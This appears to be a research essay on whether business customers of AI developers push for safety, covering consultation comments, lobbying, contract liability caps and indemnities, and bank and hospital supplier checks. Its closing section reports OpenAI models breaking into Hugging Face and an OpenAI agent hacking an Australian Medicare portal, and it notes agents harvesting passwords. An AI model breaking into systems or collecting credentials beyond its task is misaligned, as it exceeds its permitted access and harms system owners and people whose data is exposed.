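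Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, analysed all 10,068 responses. They used a language model to sort the comments and discarded 485 as too vague or off-topic. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last group combines every company outside technology with universities, trade associations and thousands of individuals, many of them angry about copyright, so its results don't separate out the views of businesses such as banks.

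Carvão and colleagues also read 45 submissions closely, including three from large companies outside technology. JPMorgan Chase praised standards that many stakeholders develop together and described its own risk controls. PepsiCo wrote about preparing workers and deploying AI responsibly. Johnson & Johnson asked for voluntary rather than compulsory standards, but Carvão and colleagues also attribute that phrase to the software company ServiceNow, so one attribution may be a mistake.

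None of these three companies asks for more developer liability or compulsory tests in the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote. Anthropic came closer, writing that the government should require developers like itself to test for critical national security risks from AI systems if there was evidence of such risks. Three submissions are a tiny sample, and Carvão and colleagues were looking for general attitudes to AI rather than views on liability. Still, Anthropic asked for more compulsory testing than its customers did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if deployers were leading the campaign.

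The developers' side was more explicit about money. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, objected to "onerous liability regimes" that would make developers pay for downstream harm. IBM wanted the law to distinguish clearly between developers' and deployers' obligations and to focus on the riskiest uses.

Two other analyses of the same comments do not isolate deployers either. *AI in every home*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, examined about 755 comments from organisations. Many wanted rules that vary with risk and some protection in high-risk uses, and even organisations that shared the administration's preference for streamlined development saw some need for guardrails. This is evidence of fairly broad support for regulation, but a rule on high-risk uses can bind a hospital that deploys a model as easily as the model's developer. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen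 and colleagues (2026) compared the topics that different groups raised. They found that the final plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, but they treated that sector as one group.

Studies of other consultations also don't separate businesses by industry. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 30 companies and 9 business associations among 326 responses to NTIA's 2024 request on models whose weights anyone can download. Businesses made up a larger share in Australia's 2023 consultation on responsible AI, with 106 companies and 30 associations among 447 published responses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew more than 60 submissions on its draft, and its summary puts industry, business and the private sector in one category. Even if all 39 business responses to NTIA had come from deployers, they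 would represent a tiny share of the companies that use AI, which is roughly what Olson's theory predicts.

Individual companies' letters may also leave out their legal demands. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests, including 709 comments from businesses. They counted the evidence commenters cited rather than the policies they wanted. For comments of equal length, trade associations cited 3.3 times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write in more general terms and leave the legal argument to their associations. If they are right, a bank that doesn't mention liability in its own letter may still have a position on it, and readers would need to check its association's filing.

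### Lobbyists by industry

Lobbying disclosures do distinguish between industries. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants AI regulation, searched filings to the US House of Representatives for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. It found that 3,570 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on these subjects in 2025 for 1,024 clients (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026, *Generative Influence*). Counting each lobbyist once per client gives 6,110 pairings, of which 5,016 involved companies or their trade groups. Software and services accounted for 1,448 of those 5,016, less than a third.

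The other two thirds include developers and other organizations as well as deployers. The industry classification puts Meta and Google under media and entertainment, and the largest client in financial services is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The total also includes chip makers, weapons manufacturers and electric utilities. Large deployers are represented too. The Retail Industry Leaders Association had 31 lobbyists who reported work on these subjects, and the American Hospital Association and Walmart had 28 each, compared with 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both developers and deployers, had 91.

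These deployers already have lobbyists, but AI developers probably outspend them. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most and OpenAI and Anthropic among those whose spending rose fastest.

The head counts show only how many lobbyists worked on AI. A lobbyist who raised AI in one meeting counts the same as one who worked on nothing else, and Tanglis and O'Grady did not record what any client asked for. The hospitals' 28 lobbyists could have spent the year seeking liability for the makers of diagnostic software or higher payments for hospitals that use it.

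## Contracts: caps, indemnities and warranties

Most deployers never write to a government about AI, but each accepts a contract with its supplier. The large developers' published standard business terms give customers that do not negotiate very little protection against a model's mistakes, but quite a lot against copyright claims.

### Caps on what a customer can recover

The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* caps either side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. It also excludes liability for some losses entirely, including lost profits, lost revenue and the cost of a replacement service. Both limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent and could have foreseen the damage.

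OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 had the same twelve-month cap and also excluded lost profits, but neither limit applied to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI has since replaced it with a version dated 1 January 2026, which has the same cap according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas describes Google Cloud's limit as tied to twelve months' fees and covering direct damages only. Microsoft sets its cap in the customer's main licensing agreement.

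Businesses that deal with a developer in other ways may get less protection. A merchant that supplies OpenAI with a product feed accepts a $1,000 liability cap under OpenAI's merchant terms.

### What developers promise about the model

OpenAI's 2025 agreement warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". This is the closest these standard terms come to guaranteeing how a model will behave, and its value depends on what OpenAI chooses to put in the documentation. A customer has a claim if a documented setting that makes the model answer in a fixed format stops working, but a mistake by the model is not a breach if the documentation warns that it can make mistakes. The same agreement disclaims any promise that outputs will be accurate or that OpenAI will correct defects.

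Anthropic does not offer even this warranty. It warrants only that it has authority to enter the contract and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules. It also promises to comply with the laws that apply to how it provides the service. But the customer must evaluate the outputs and tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. To comply, a bank would have to warn borrowers that its assistant's answer about early repayment might be false. Synthedia, in *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, quoted a similar warning about inaccurate output from an earlier version of Google's Workspace terms.

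The terms for agents shift even more responsibility to the customer. Microsoft's product terms, as of August 2026, make customers responsible for the design and use of any agent they build on its AI services. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers to supervise its agentic features and take responsibility for those features' actions, including purchases. A bank might want a promise that its assistant will never move money without confirmation, but the standard terms make the bank responsible for the transaction.

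Developers make much firmer promises about data than about a model's behaviour. Their contracts bar Anthropic from training models on its business customers' content, and bar OpenAI and Microsoft from doing so without the customer's agreement or instructions. Promises about data are easier to keep because they depend only on the developer's own staff and systems.

Customers also have little contractual protection when a model changes. If an update materially reduces what OpenAI's service can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, which then has five business days to decide whether to leave. The clause does not require notice before the update takes effect, and five days is little time for a bank that has to test a replacement. An update that kept every function but made the model misread European dates might not trigger the clause.

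Anthropic must give thirty days' notice before it ends a customer's contract without cause, but its commercial terms set no notice period for retiring a model. Developers usually announce retirement dates in their technical documentation instead. A 2020 version of Google Cloud's terms promised at least twelve months' notice before changes that would break a customer's connection to a Google interface, with exceptions for legal, security and cost reasons. That promise is less useful for a model than for conventional software, because a model's answers can change while the interface stays the same.

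### What a retailer would recover

Suppose a retailer pays a developer $200,000 a year, and the retailer's shopping assistant offers customers a discount that does not exist. The retailer honours the offers, which costs it $3 million, but the contract caps liability at twelve months' fees, or $200,000.

In one version of this example, the developer's documentation describes a setting that restricts the assistant to prices in the retailer's catalogue, and the setting fails. The developer has breached its warranty, so the retailer can claim its loss up to the $200,000 cap. It bears the other $2.8 million, or 93% of the loss, unless it has insurance.

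In the other version, the assistant made a mistake, but the retailer had accepted the service "as is", with no warranty. With no broken promise to sue over, the retailer recovers nothing under the contract. It could sue for negligence, but courts are often reluctant to let one business recover purely financial losses from another this way, and a cap like Anthropic's would apply even if the claim succeeded.

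| Situation | Most the retailer can recover | Loss it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Breached warranty, after a full year of payments | $200,000 | $2,800,000 |
| Breached warranty, after three months of payments | $50,000 | $2,950,000 |
| Breached warranty, but the whole loss is lost profit | $0 | $3,000,000 |
| No warranty | $0 | $3,000,000 |
| Copyright judgment against the retailer, covered by an indemnity outside the cap | $3,000,000 | $0 |

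The figure in the three-month row follows from the cap's wording, because the cap is based on fees already paid rather than a year's fees at the contract price. New customers therefore have the least protection, and they have also had the least time to find the model's faults.

### What customers must indemnify

The caps limit both sides' liability, but they don't cover indemnities, and customers often give broader indemnities than they receive. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer must cover third-party claims related to the applications it builds, its content, or any use that breaches the agreement. If a borrower sued OpenAI over a bank's assistant, the bank would probably have to defend OpenAI and pay any damages, with no limit. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud's customers must likewise defend Google against claims over their data and applications, and the twelve-month cap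 does not apply to that duty.

Anthropic's version is narrower. Its customers cover claims about the data they supply and about uses that violate Anthropic's policies or restrictions, but not every claim about an application. OpenAI's wording has become broader. Its older *Business Terms* made customers cover claims about their inputs, while the 2025 agreement that replaced them refers to "Customer Content", which the older terms defined to include outputs as well.

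Microsoft asks the most of customers who use its services in dangerous settings. Its product terms define "High-Risk Use" as any use in which a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer must pay, without a cap, for claims arising from such use, even claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently. A hospital or chemical plant that accepted this clause would be insuring Microsoft against its own mistakes. Colorado has banned some indemnities in AI contracts, but elsewhere a business customer that wants to avoid such a clause mostly has to negotiate its removal.

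### How copyright indemnities spread

Copyright is the one area where developers have accepted open-ended liability for their customers. If someone claims that a customer's paid and authorised use of Anthropic's service infringes their intellectual property, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment. The promise covers training data and outputs, and the liability cap does not apply to it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft make broadly similar promises.

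All four attach conditions or exclusions. OpenAI's six exclusions include cases where the customer should have known that an output was likely to infringe, or combined the output with another company's products. The second could matter a good deal to a retailer, which will nearly always combine a model with other software. OpenAI also excludes beta services, and Google Cloud covers only the "generally available" versions of its models, so a customer that uses a new model in preview may have to do without the indemnity.

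Customers can also lose their cover by switching off safeguards. Microsoft withdraws its protection if the customer disabled the content filters "or other safety systems" while producing the disputed output. Customers that can configure those systems must also adopt the safeguards listed in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, reported in August 2026 that this now applies even to customers that leave the default settings unchanged. Here the developer uses the contract to demand safer conduct from the customer. The demand has some value beyond copyright, since a company that turned off a filter against other harmful content could also lose its protection against copyright claims.

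The indemnities spread quickly. Microsoft announced its commitment in September 2023. Google changed its generative AI terms on 12 October, according to Google Cloud's change log (2026), and announced indemnities for both training data and outputs. OpenAI followed with its "Copyright Shield" in November. Anthropic announced an indemnity on 19 December, as the law firm Proskauer reported in *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

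This concession looks much more like a result of competition than of negotiation by a few large customers. Three rivals matched Microsoft within four months. Google put the concession in its public terms, so all its customers got it automatically, which Google Cloud presented as a benefit of the offer. If a few large customers had forced the concession, it would probably have appeared first in their private contracts and reached everyone else slowly, if at all. However, private deals are confidential, and some large customers may have won similar terms earlier.

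But vendors would not have competed by offering an indemnity that nobody wanted. According to the news report *Microsoft ai assume responsibility copyright lawsuit*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted to handle the uncertainty in copyright law without driving people away from generative AI. Customers seem to have applied pressure by hesitating to buy. This avoids Olson's problem, because a company that delays a purchase protects itself whether or not others do the same.

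The concession probably also cost developers little. Copyright owners were already suing them over training data, so they had to defend the legality of their training whether or not they protected customers. They also had good reason to want their own lawyers in charge if a customer was sued over the same question, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's indemnities give the developer control of the defence. A promise to pay for every wrong answer, by contrast, would expose a developer to frequent claims, because wrong answers are common, and the losses would depend on what each customer did with them.

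Not every developer made the concession. SAMexpert reviewed Microsoft's product terms of January 2026 and found that Mistral indemnifies customers that use its models through Microsoft, while Meta and Black Forest Labs, whose models Microsoft also offers, ask customers to indemnify them. The wording can also change. In June 2026 Microsoft removed a paragraph about the copyright cover for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, without listing the change, although SAMexpert concluded that the cover remained.

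### Contracts across the wider market

Banks often buy from a software firm rather than directly from a lab, so smaller vendors' terms matter too. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Mack, 2025) compares AI vendors' contracts with those for ordinary online software, using data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. Stanford's CodeX centre published the article.

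| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims more rights over customer data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| Indemnifies third-party intellectual-property claims | 33% | Not given |

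Mack describes the data as a "sampling of contracts" and doesn't give the sample size or name the vendors. The contracts appear to be standard forms, which may differ from what large customers sign. The sample may also be small. The smallest sample that would produce all the percentages for AI vendors is 24 contracts (with counts of 4, 8, 9, 21 and 22), though larger samples could produce them too.

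If there were only 24 contracts, the difference on vendor caps would amount to one or two of them and would not be meaningful. The difference on documentation would be harder to dismiss, because if AI vendors offered that warranty as often as other software vendors, only about one in a hundred samples of 24 contracts would have four or fewer that included it.

These figures do not support the claim that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at one month's fees, although people often cite them for it. Mack writes that AI vendors often set caps below industry norms but gives no amounts, and the large developers' published caps are twelve months' fees.

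OpenAI's and Anthropic's copyright indemnities protect only their direct customers. If a software firm builds a product on Claude and sells it to a bank, Anthropic's indemnity covers the software firm, and the bank has only whatever indemnity the software firm offers. In Mack's data, two-thirds of AI vendors offer none. Many businesses at the end of the supply chain therefore did not benefit when the large developers competed on copyright protection.

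### What large buyers can negotiate

Large customers can negotiate instead of accepting a standard form. They commonly ask for a higher liability cap (sometimes a separate one for data breaches), a right to audit the supplier, and advance notice of changes. Norhashim reports that banks have begun to negotiate specific terms with developers, which suggests that some large customers are seeking such protections. Signed agreements are usually confidential, so there is little public evidence of how often they succeed. Developers may also treat their existing practices as meeting a customer's request. OpenAI, for example, gives customers a copy of its latest independent audit reports once a year on request, but those audits cover security and do not test how its models behave.

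One modified agreement is public. The General Services Administration, which buys for US government agencies, approved a version of OpenAI's services agreement on 30 April 2026. The customer no longer indemnifies OpenAI, as it did under the 2025 standard text. The customer also gets a refund of unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service, and the liability cap does not apply to fraud or to death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence.

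The government got these terms partly because of federal law, so a private bank could not count on getting them too. Federal agencies generally cannot promise open-ended indemnities, because that could commit money Congress has not approved, and the agreement also follows federal law on contract disputes.

Much of the standard text survived, which is perhaps more telling. Even a buyer as large as the US government accepted the twelve-month cap, the disclaimer of accuracy and sole responsibility for evaluating outputs, although the published agreement does not show whether the government asked for better terms.

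*Pro-Buyer AI Addendum* (Lutz, Rubin and colleagues, 2024), a template that an American Bar Association task force helped to produce, shows what buyers' lawyers would like from AI vendors. A business would attach it to its main contract with a vendor, particularly when spending a substantial amount. The vendor would warrant that the system is fit for purpose and free from defects, and that it will not give biased output or "cause any Harm", which includes economic loss. The vendor would also test the system for biased or harmful output before using it for the customer, and carry at least $5 million of cyber-liability insurance per incident.

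The vendor would be liable for losses even when they came from "unpredictable behavior of the AI System's algorithms", whereas vendors usually cite unpredictability as their reason for promising nothing. But the template does not lift a cap in the main contract, so a retailer that attached it to a standard agreement might have a far stronger claim for its $3 million and still recover only $200,000. The template also omits two of the common requests, a right to audit the vendor and advance notice of changes to the model.

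A template is only a buyer's opening request. Lutz and colleagues advise buyers to seek these terms "as much as practicable and commercially reasonable", which implies that many will not get them.

### Weak demand or weak bargaining power

Customers may get poor terms from developers because they lack the bargaining power to get better ones or because they don't push hard for them. Some evidence counts against the first explanation. In Mack's data, 81% of ordinary online software vendors also cap their liability, and in many of those markets customers can choose among dozens of suppliers. American courts were upholding limits tied to the licence fee before generative AI existed, as they did against the construction company Mortenson. The small number of AI labs therefore cannot be the main reason for the caps, though it may make them harder to remove.

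Weak demand for a higher cap can also be quite rational. Suppose the retailer has a 1% chance each year of the $3 million mistake, and that only one such mistake in four breaches a warranty. On average, the standard terms would pay it $500 a year ($200,000 × 1% × 25%). Different improvements would raise that figure as follows:

| Terms | Average recovery per year |
|---|---|
| Cap of $200,000, limited warranty | $500 |
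| Cap of $1 million, limited warranty | $2,500 |
| Cap of $200,000, every such mistake breaches a warranty | $2,000 |
| Cap of $1 million, every such mistake breaches a warranty | $10,000 |

Raising the cap fivefold is worth only $2,000 a year on its own, which would pay for a few hours of a commercial lawyer's time. A wider warranty alone is worth even less. Together they are worth $9,500, but the retailer would have to win two difficult concessions. Many companies would sensibly put the effort into checking the supplier before signing instead, or into limiting what the assistant may offer.

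The developer would still have good reason to refuse better terms to a powerful customer. If it has a thousand customers like this retailer, it collects $200 million a year from them. One faulty update could cause the same mistake at all of them, with losses of $3 billion. Under the present caps, the developer would owe at most $200 million, a year's revenue from these customers. Without the caps, it could go bankrupt, and customers would then recover much less than their contracts promised. The developer could give better terms to a few customers, but not to everyone at anything like the current price.

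The absence of a documentation warranty from Anthropic's terms is harder to interpret. OpenAI's agreement includes one, so a developer of general-purpose models can offer it, yet businesses buy from Anthropic without it. Customers might lack the power to demand the warranty. They might also have noticed that a promise to match the documentation gives them little protection when the documentation includes warnings about errors. Distinguishing these explanations would require contract drafts that show which clauses customers requested and then gave up.

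The bar association template is the closest public substitute, because buyers' lawyers wrote it without having to negotiate with a developer. Their demands on accuracy, bias and liability go well beyond the labs' standard terms, so at least some business customers probably want more than they get. The lawyers did not ask for tests of dangerous capabilities or for evidence of how a model behaves when it is not being monitored. The promise that the system will not "cause any Harm" does little to make up for these omissions, since a buyer can usually claim only for its own losses.

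## Purchasing requirements and supplier checks

A buyer that cannot get a developer to promise much in a contract can still ask questions before it signs, and decline to buy if the answers are poor. Banks and hospitals already vet suppliers this way, partly because their regulators expect it. Asking costs much less than suing or lobbying, so the questions are a fairly good guide to what these buyers worry about.

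### How a bank vets an AI supplier

American banks follow guidance on outside suppliers that the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued in June 2023. The guidance covers planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies* (2023).

The bank that buys a customer-service assistant from a software firm first adds the firm to its inventory of suppliers, noting what the assistant does, what data it handles and how much harm a failure could cause. The bank examines an assistant that can issue refunds more closely than a program that books meeting rooms. The lab that trained the underlying model is a subcontractor, which bankers call a "fourth party".

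The bank then sends the firm a questionnaire. It typically covers finances, legal compliance, information security and incident reporting, as listed in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026). For an AI product, the bank might also ask which model it runs on and how much notice customers get before that model changes. The firm supports its answers with evidence, such as an auditor's report on its security and the results of accuracy tests.

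A careful bank also runs its own tests, but these reveal little about rare failures. If the assistant answers 500 typical questions without a mistake, the bank can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.6%, which could mean up to about 6,000 wrong answers in a million conversations a year. To rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the bank would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. A developer whose model serves millions of people is far more likely to have seen such failures, so the bank depends on the developer to report them.

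A risk committee then approves the assistant, rejects it or sets conditions, such as having staff confirm every refund. After the launch, the bank tracks errors and complaints and repeats its tests when the model changes. It also needs an exit plan, such as a second supplier or enough trained staff to answer the phones.

This process suits conventional software better than AI, because developers update their models often and a model may behave differently across settings. The Consumer Bankers Association concedes that even a supplier acting in good faith may be unable to provide all the information the process assumes it can.

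### Rules for banks as leverage over suppliers

The 2023 guidance is addressed to banks and does not bind suppliers, but banks use it in negotiations. The Consumer Bankers Association and three other trade groups wrote their report after a roundtable attended by JPMorgan Chase, Capital One, PNC, Anthropic and others. Banks told the groups that they cite specific passages of the guidance when a supplier, including an AI company, resists a request for information.

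The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot give way can be in a stronger position than one who can. A bank that can tell a supplier "our examiners will not accept this" is therefore more likely to get an answer than one that asks only out of curiosity.

The guidance constrains banks only loosely, however. If a supplier refuses to answer, the bank may document the gap, find other ways to reduce the risk and still sign the contract. The trade groups asked the agencies not to criticise banks for lacking information that is "not commercially obtainable". That is a reasonable request from a small bank facing a giant supplier, but a developer that knows examiners will excuse its customers has less reason to answer those customers' questions.

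The groups also asked the agencies to confirm that a bank does not have to directly supervise its suppliers' subcontractors. In the example, the bank would check how the software firm manages the lab, but the software firm, a smaller company with less bargaining power than the bank, would examine the lab itself.

The groups suggested that banks report suppliers that refuse to cooperate, to put some pressure back on those suppliers. The agencies could use the reports to choose which companies to examine directly under the Bank Service Company Act, which gives the agencies authority over companies that provide services to banks. The groups also encouraged the agencies to study whether the act covers all the technology companies that banks now depend on, and to tell Congress if it does not.

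This is close to business customers asking government to be tougher on AI developers, although the groups did not recommend relying on the act immediately. They wanted suppliers to disclose development data, performance figures, incident response plans and lists of subcontractors. Some of that would help people outside banking, since a developer that had to document its incidents for bank examiners would find them harder to ignore. The report contains no request for tests of dangerous capabilities.

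American regulators have since moved towards less detail. In April 2026 they replaced their guidance on managing model risk, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* shows that the new text has a section on products from outside vendors, but generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. One participant in the bankers' roundtable cited this exclusion as the sort of change that could damage supplier checks.

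In September the agencies also proposed replacing the 2023 guidance on suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal omits the lists of factors to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers. It would also let banks leave low-risk suppliers out of their inventories and give more weight to a bank's own judgement. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do on their behalf, but would lose some of the text they cite to suppliers. The agencies extended the comment period to 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

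The agencies do accept that "core providers", the companies that run banks' central record-keeping systems, sometimes offer banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Banks make the same complaint about AI developers.

European banks have firmer legal backing. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Contracts for critical functions must give the bank and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and provide for an orderly exit. A supplier that refuses these terms cannot lawfully support those functions. European authorities can also oversee critical suppliers directly. Their first list of such suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the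 cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some participants in the roundtable thought DORA was too restrictive, especially on subcontractors. They seem to want rules detailed enough to show to a supplier but not so strict that they stop a bank from buying.

### What banks and hospitals have asked for

The best-known public demand from a large buyer is an April 2025 letter to JPMorganChase's software suppliers from Patrick Opet, the bank's chief information security officer. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet (2025) complained that competition had led software companies to put releasing features quickly ahead of security. He asked them to prioritize security at least as highly as new products, to ship products with secure default settings, and to provide continuous evidence that their controls work instead of relying on annual checks.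 He also urged other customers to reject risky ways of connecting outside software to their systems until suppliers offered something better.

AI is a minor part of Opet's letter. His example is an AI calendar service with access to company email, which would expose confidential messages if an attacker took over the service. He also warned that AI agents spread existing weaknesses faster. Buckley (2025) wrote in *Infrastructure for Trust*, an article for the trade association techUK, that JPMorgan now required suppliers to document their training data, model development and fairness assessments, but the letter contains no such requirement.

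JPMorgan's binding demands on suppliers are in its minimum controls. *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (JPMorganChase, 2025) lists that year's changes, none specific to AI. Suppliers must now keep an inventory of the components in their software, encrypt all storage that holds the bank's data, and test how they would recover if a subcontractor failed. They must also notify the bank before making any change that materially affects its services. An AI developer subject to that rule would have to give advance notice of significant model updates, which OpenAI's standard terms do not promise. Whether JPMorgan has obtained such notice from any lab is not public.

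Other banks have pooled their work through FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework v1 Released* reports 34 documented risks and mitigations, which contributors matched to seven outside references, including the EU AI Act and lists of common security flaws. The risks include invented answers, outputs that vary between runs, and model version changes. Later entries cover risks involving agents, such as attackers planting false information in the memory an agent keeps between tasks, or agents harvesting passwords.

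The framework is mainly for banks' own use, and FINOS (2025) described it as a playbook that a financial institution can add to its existing risk controls. A related project could put more pressure on suppliers, because it aims to set a common baseline of AI controls for the whole sector. FINOS said the project's participants include banks such as Citi, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America, and technology companies such as Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Because these suppliers are helping to write the baseline, they will probably find most of it acceptable, but it may still raise the standard for smaller vendors that do less today.

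In September 2025, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, announced guidance it had produced with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals (CHAI, 2025). *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends that hospitals ask a vendor how it tested a tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it would validate or adjust the tool on data that resemble the hospital's own patients. Hospitals should also request a list of known risks and limitations, perhaps as a model card, and agree with the vendor on who monitors the tool after installation. Receiving notice of model updates would let a hospital repeat its checks when needed.

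These questions about performance are more specific than anything in JPMorgan's letter, but hospitals do not have to ask them. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, and the planned certification is also voluntary. The Joint Commission and CHAI also prefer confidential, voluntary reporting of AI errors, partly because it avoids a new "regulatory burden". They want vendors to be more open with hospitals but do not ask the government to require this.

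| Buyer | Request | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | At least equal priority for security and new features | Security |
| JPMorgan | Continuous evidence that security controls work | Security |
| JPMorgan | Notice before changes that materially affect the service | Reliability |
| JPMorgan | Tested recovery plans, including for a subcontractor's failure | Reliability |
| Banks in FINOS | Protection against tampering with an agent's memory | Security |
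| Banks in FINOS | Controls on agents that could harvest passwords | Security, with some bearing on alignment |
| Banks in FINOS | Management of invented answers and changing outputs | Reliability |
| Hospitals | Test results for the intended use, and validation on local data | Reliability |
| Hospitals | Disclosure of bias, known risks and limitations | Reliability |
| Hospitals | Audits of how the vendor uses patient data | Security |

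The password entry matters for alignment because an agent might collect credentials to finish its task, even with no attacker involved. None of the requests covers how a model behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, or how it could help a malicious user elsewhere.

### How many buyers check, and how well

Almost all American banks are required to check their suppliers. The Consumer Bankers Association counts more than 4,000 banking organisations that must manage supplier risk. More than 100 financial institutions helped to develop a framework for AI risk that the US Treasury released in February 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework has 230 control objectives, some of which cover suppliers. Neither figure for institutions measures how many banks have tested a model.

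The Joint Commission (2025) said its partnership with CHAI would promote good practice in over 80% of American healthcare organisations. That is the potential audience for the guidance, and far fewer organisations may follow it.

Many hospitals use AI and predictive models without checking their accuracy on local data. In a 2023 survey analyzed in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), 65% of hospitals reported using such models. Of those, 61% (about 40% of all hospitals) had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with healthy operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to have checked accuracy locally. The survey mostly predates the spread of generative AI, which is harder to test because there is often no single right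 answer.

Small hospitals have trouble checking a vendor's claims because they have few patients as well as limited money. Suppose a vendor says its software catches 80% of sepsis cases, and a small hospital has 25 cases in a year. If the software catches 17 of them, or 68%, the hospital can't conclude much, because a result that poor would occur by chance about one year in nine even if the vendor's figure were correct. A large health system that found the same 68% rate across 1,000 cases could be almost certain that the software was worse than advertised. The small hospital has little choice but to trust the vendor or rely on results from a larger hospital with similar patients.

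Small banks are in a similar position, and shared checks could help them. The Consumer Bankers Association wants a "common app", a standard set of questions that a supplier answers once for all its bank customers. If 4,000 banks each spent 50 hours vetting the same developer, they would spend 200,000 hours producing largely the same file. A common form would save most of that time. It would also avoid the problem Olson described, because a small bank would benefit from answers it could never have persuaded a developer to give on its own.

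The danger is that everyone then relies on the same form. If the form left out a question about, say, how the model behaves when it has access to passwords, 4,000 banks would all miss the problem. Suppliers would also have a strong interest in helping to write the form.

### Public buyers

Governments publish their purchasing terms more often than companies do, and some have tried a shared form. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, offers a fact sheet for AI suppliers. Suppliers use it to describe a system's purpose, training data and measured performance, and the conditions in which it performs poorly. A small town can send the form to a supplier even if nobody on its staff has the expertise to write one.

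The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers, updated in March 2025, go further because they create obligations. The version for high-risk systems covers risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and audits, and a lighter version covers other systems. Much of this follows the AI Act, so a supplier of a high-risk system often has to do it anyway. The clauses leave liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer with a strong claim could still recover little money, as with the American Bar Association template.

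US federal rules focus on different matters. In April 2025 the White House's budget office told agencies to stop suppliers from training models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid depending on one supplier, both ordinary concerns for a large customer. But that July, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contracts must include these terms, and if an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke them, it can charge the supplier for removing the model.

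The principles are a rare case of a customer setting terms for how a general-purpose model answers. They undermine the argument that developers could never accept a buyer's conditions on a model's behaviour. They also show that a powerful buyer will use such conditions to pursue its own priorities, which may not include safety. The same government accepted OpenAI's disclaimer of accuracy in its 2026 agreement.

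### After the break-ins of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 gave business customers an obvious reason to ask for more. In July OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test for which it had deliberately relaxed some restrictions (Alspach, 2026, *OpenAI Hugging Face Hack Shows Autonomous Threats Are ‘No Longer Theoretical’*). In September the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked its Medicare statistics portal in June. The agent reached non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

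There is no public evidence that business customers changed their requirements for AI suppliers in response to either incident. Much of the advice they received was about their own conduct. Executives at Accenture and another IT services company told Alspach that the Hugging Face attack showed the danger of deploying AI without proper security and governance. Des Viranna of Altis Consulting argued in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* that the most important protections "have to be built inside the organisation". Consultants who help companies build such protections have an interest in saying so, but the advice may well be practical for a company that cannot change its supplier's training methods.

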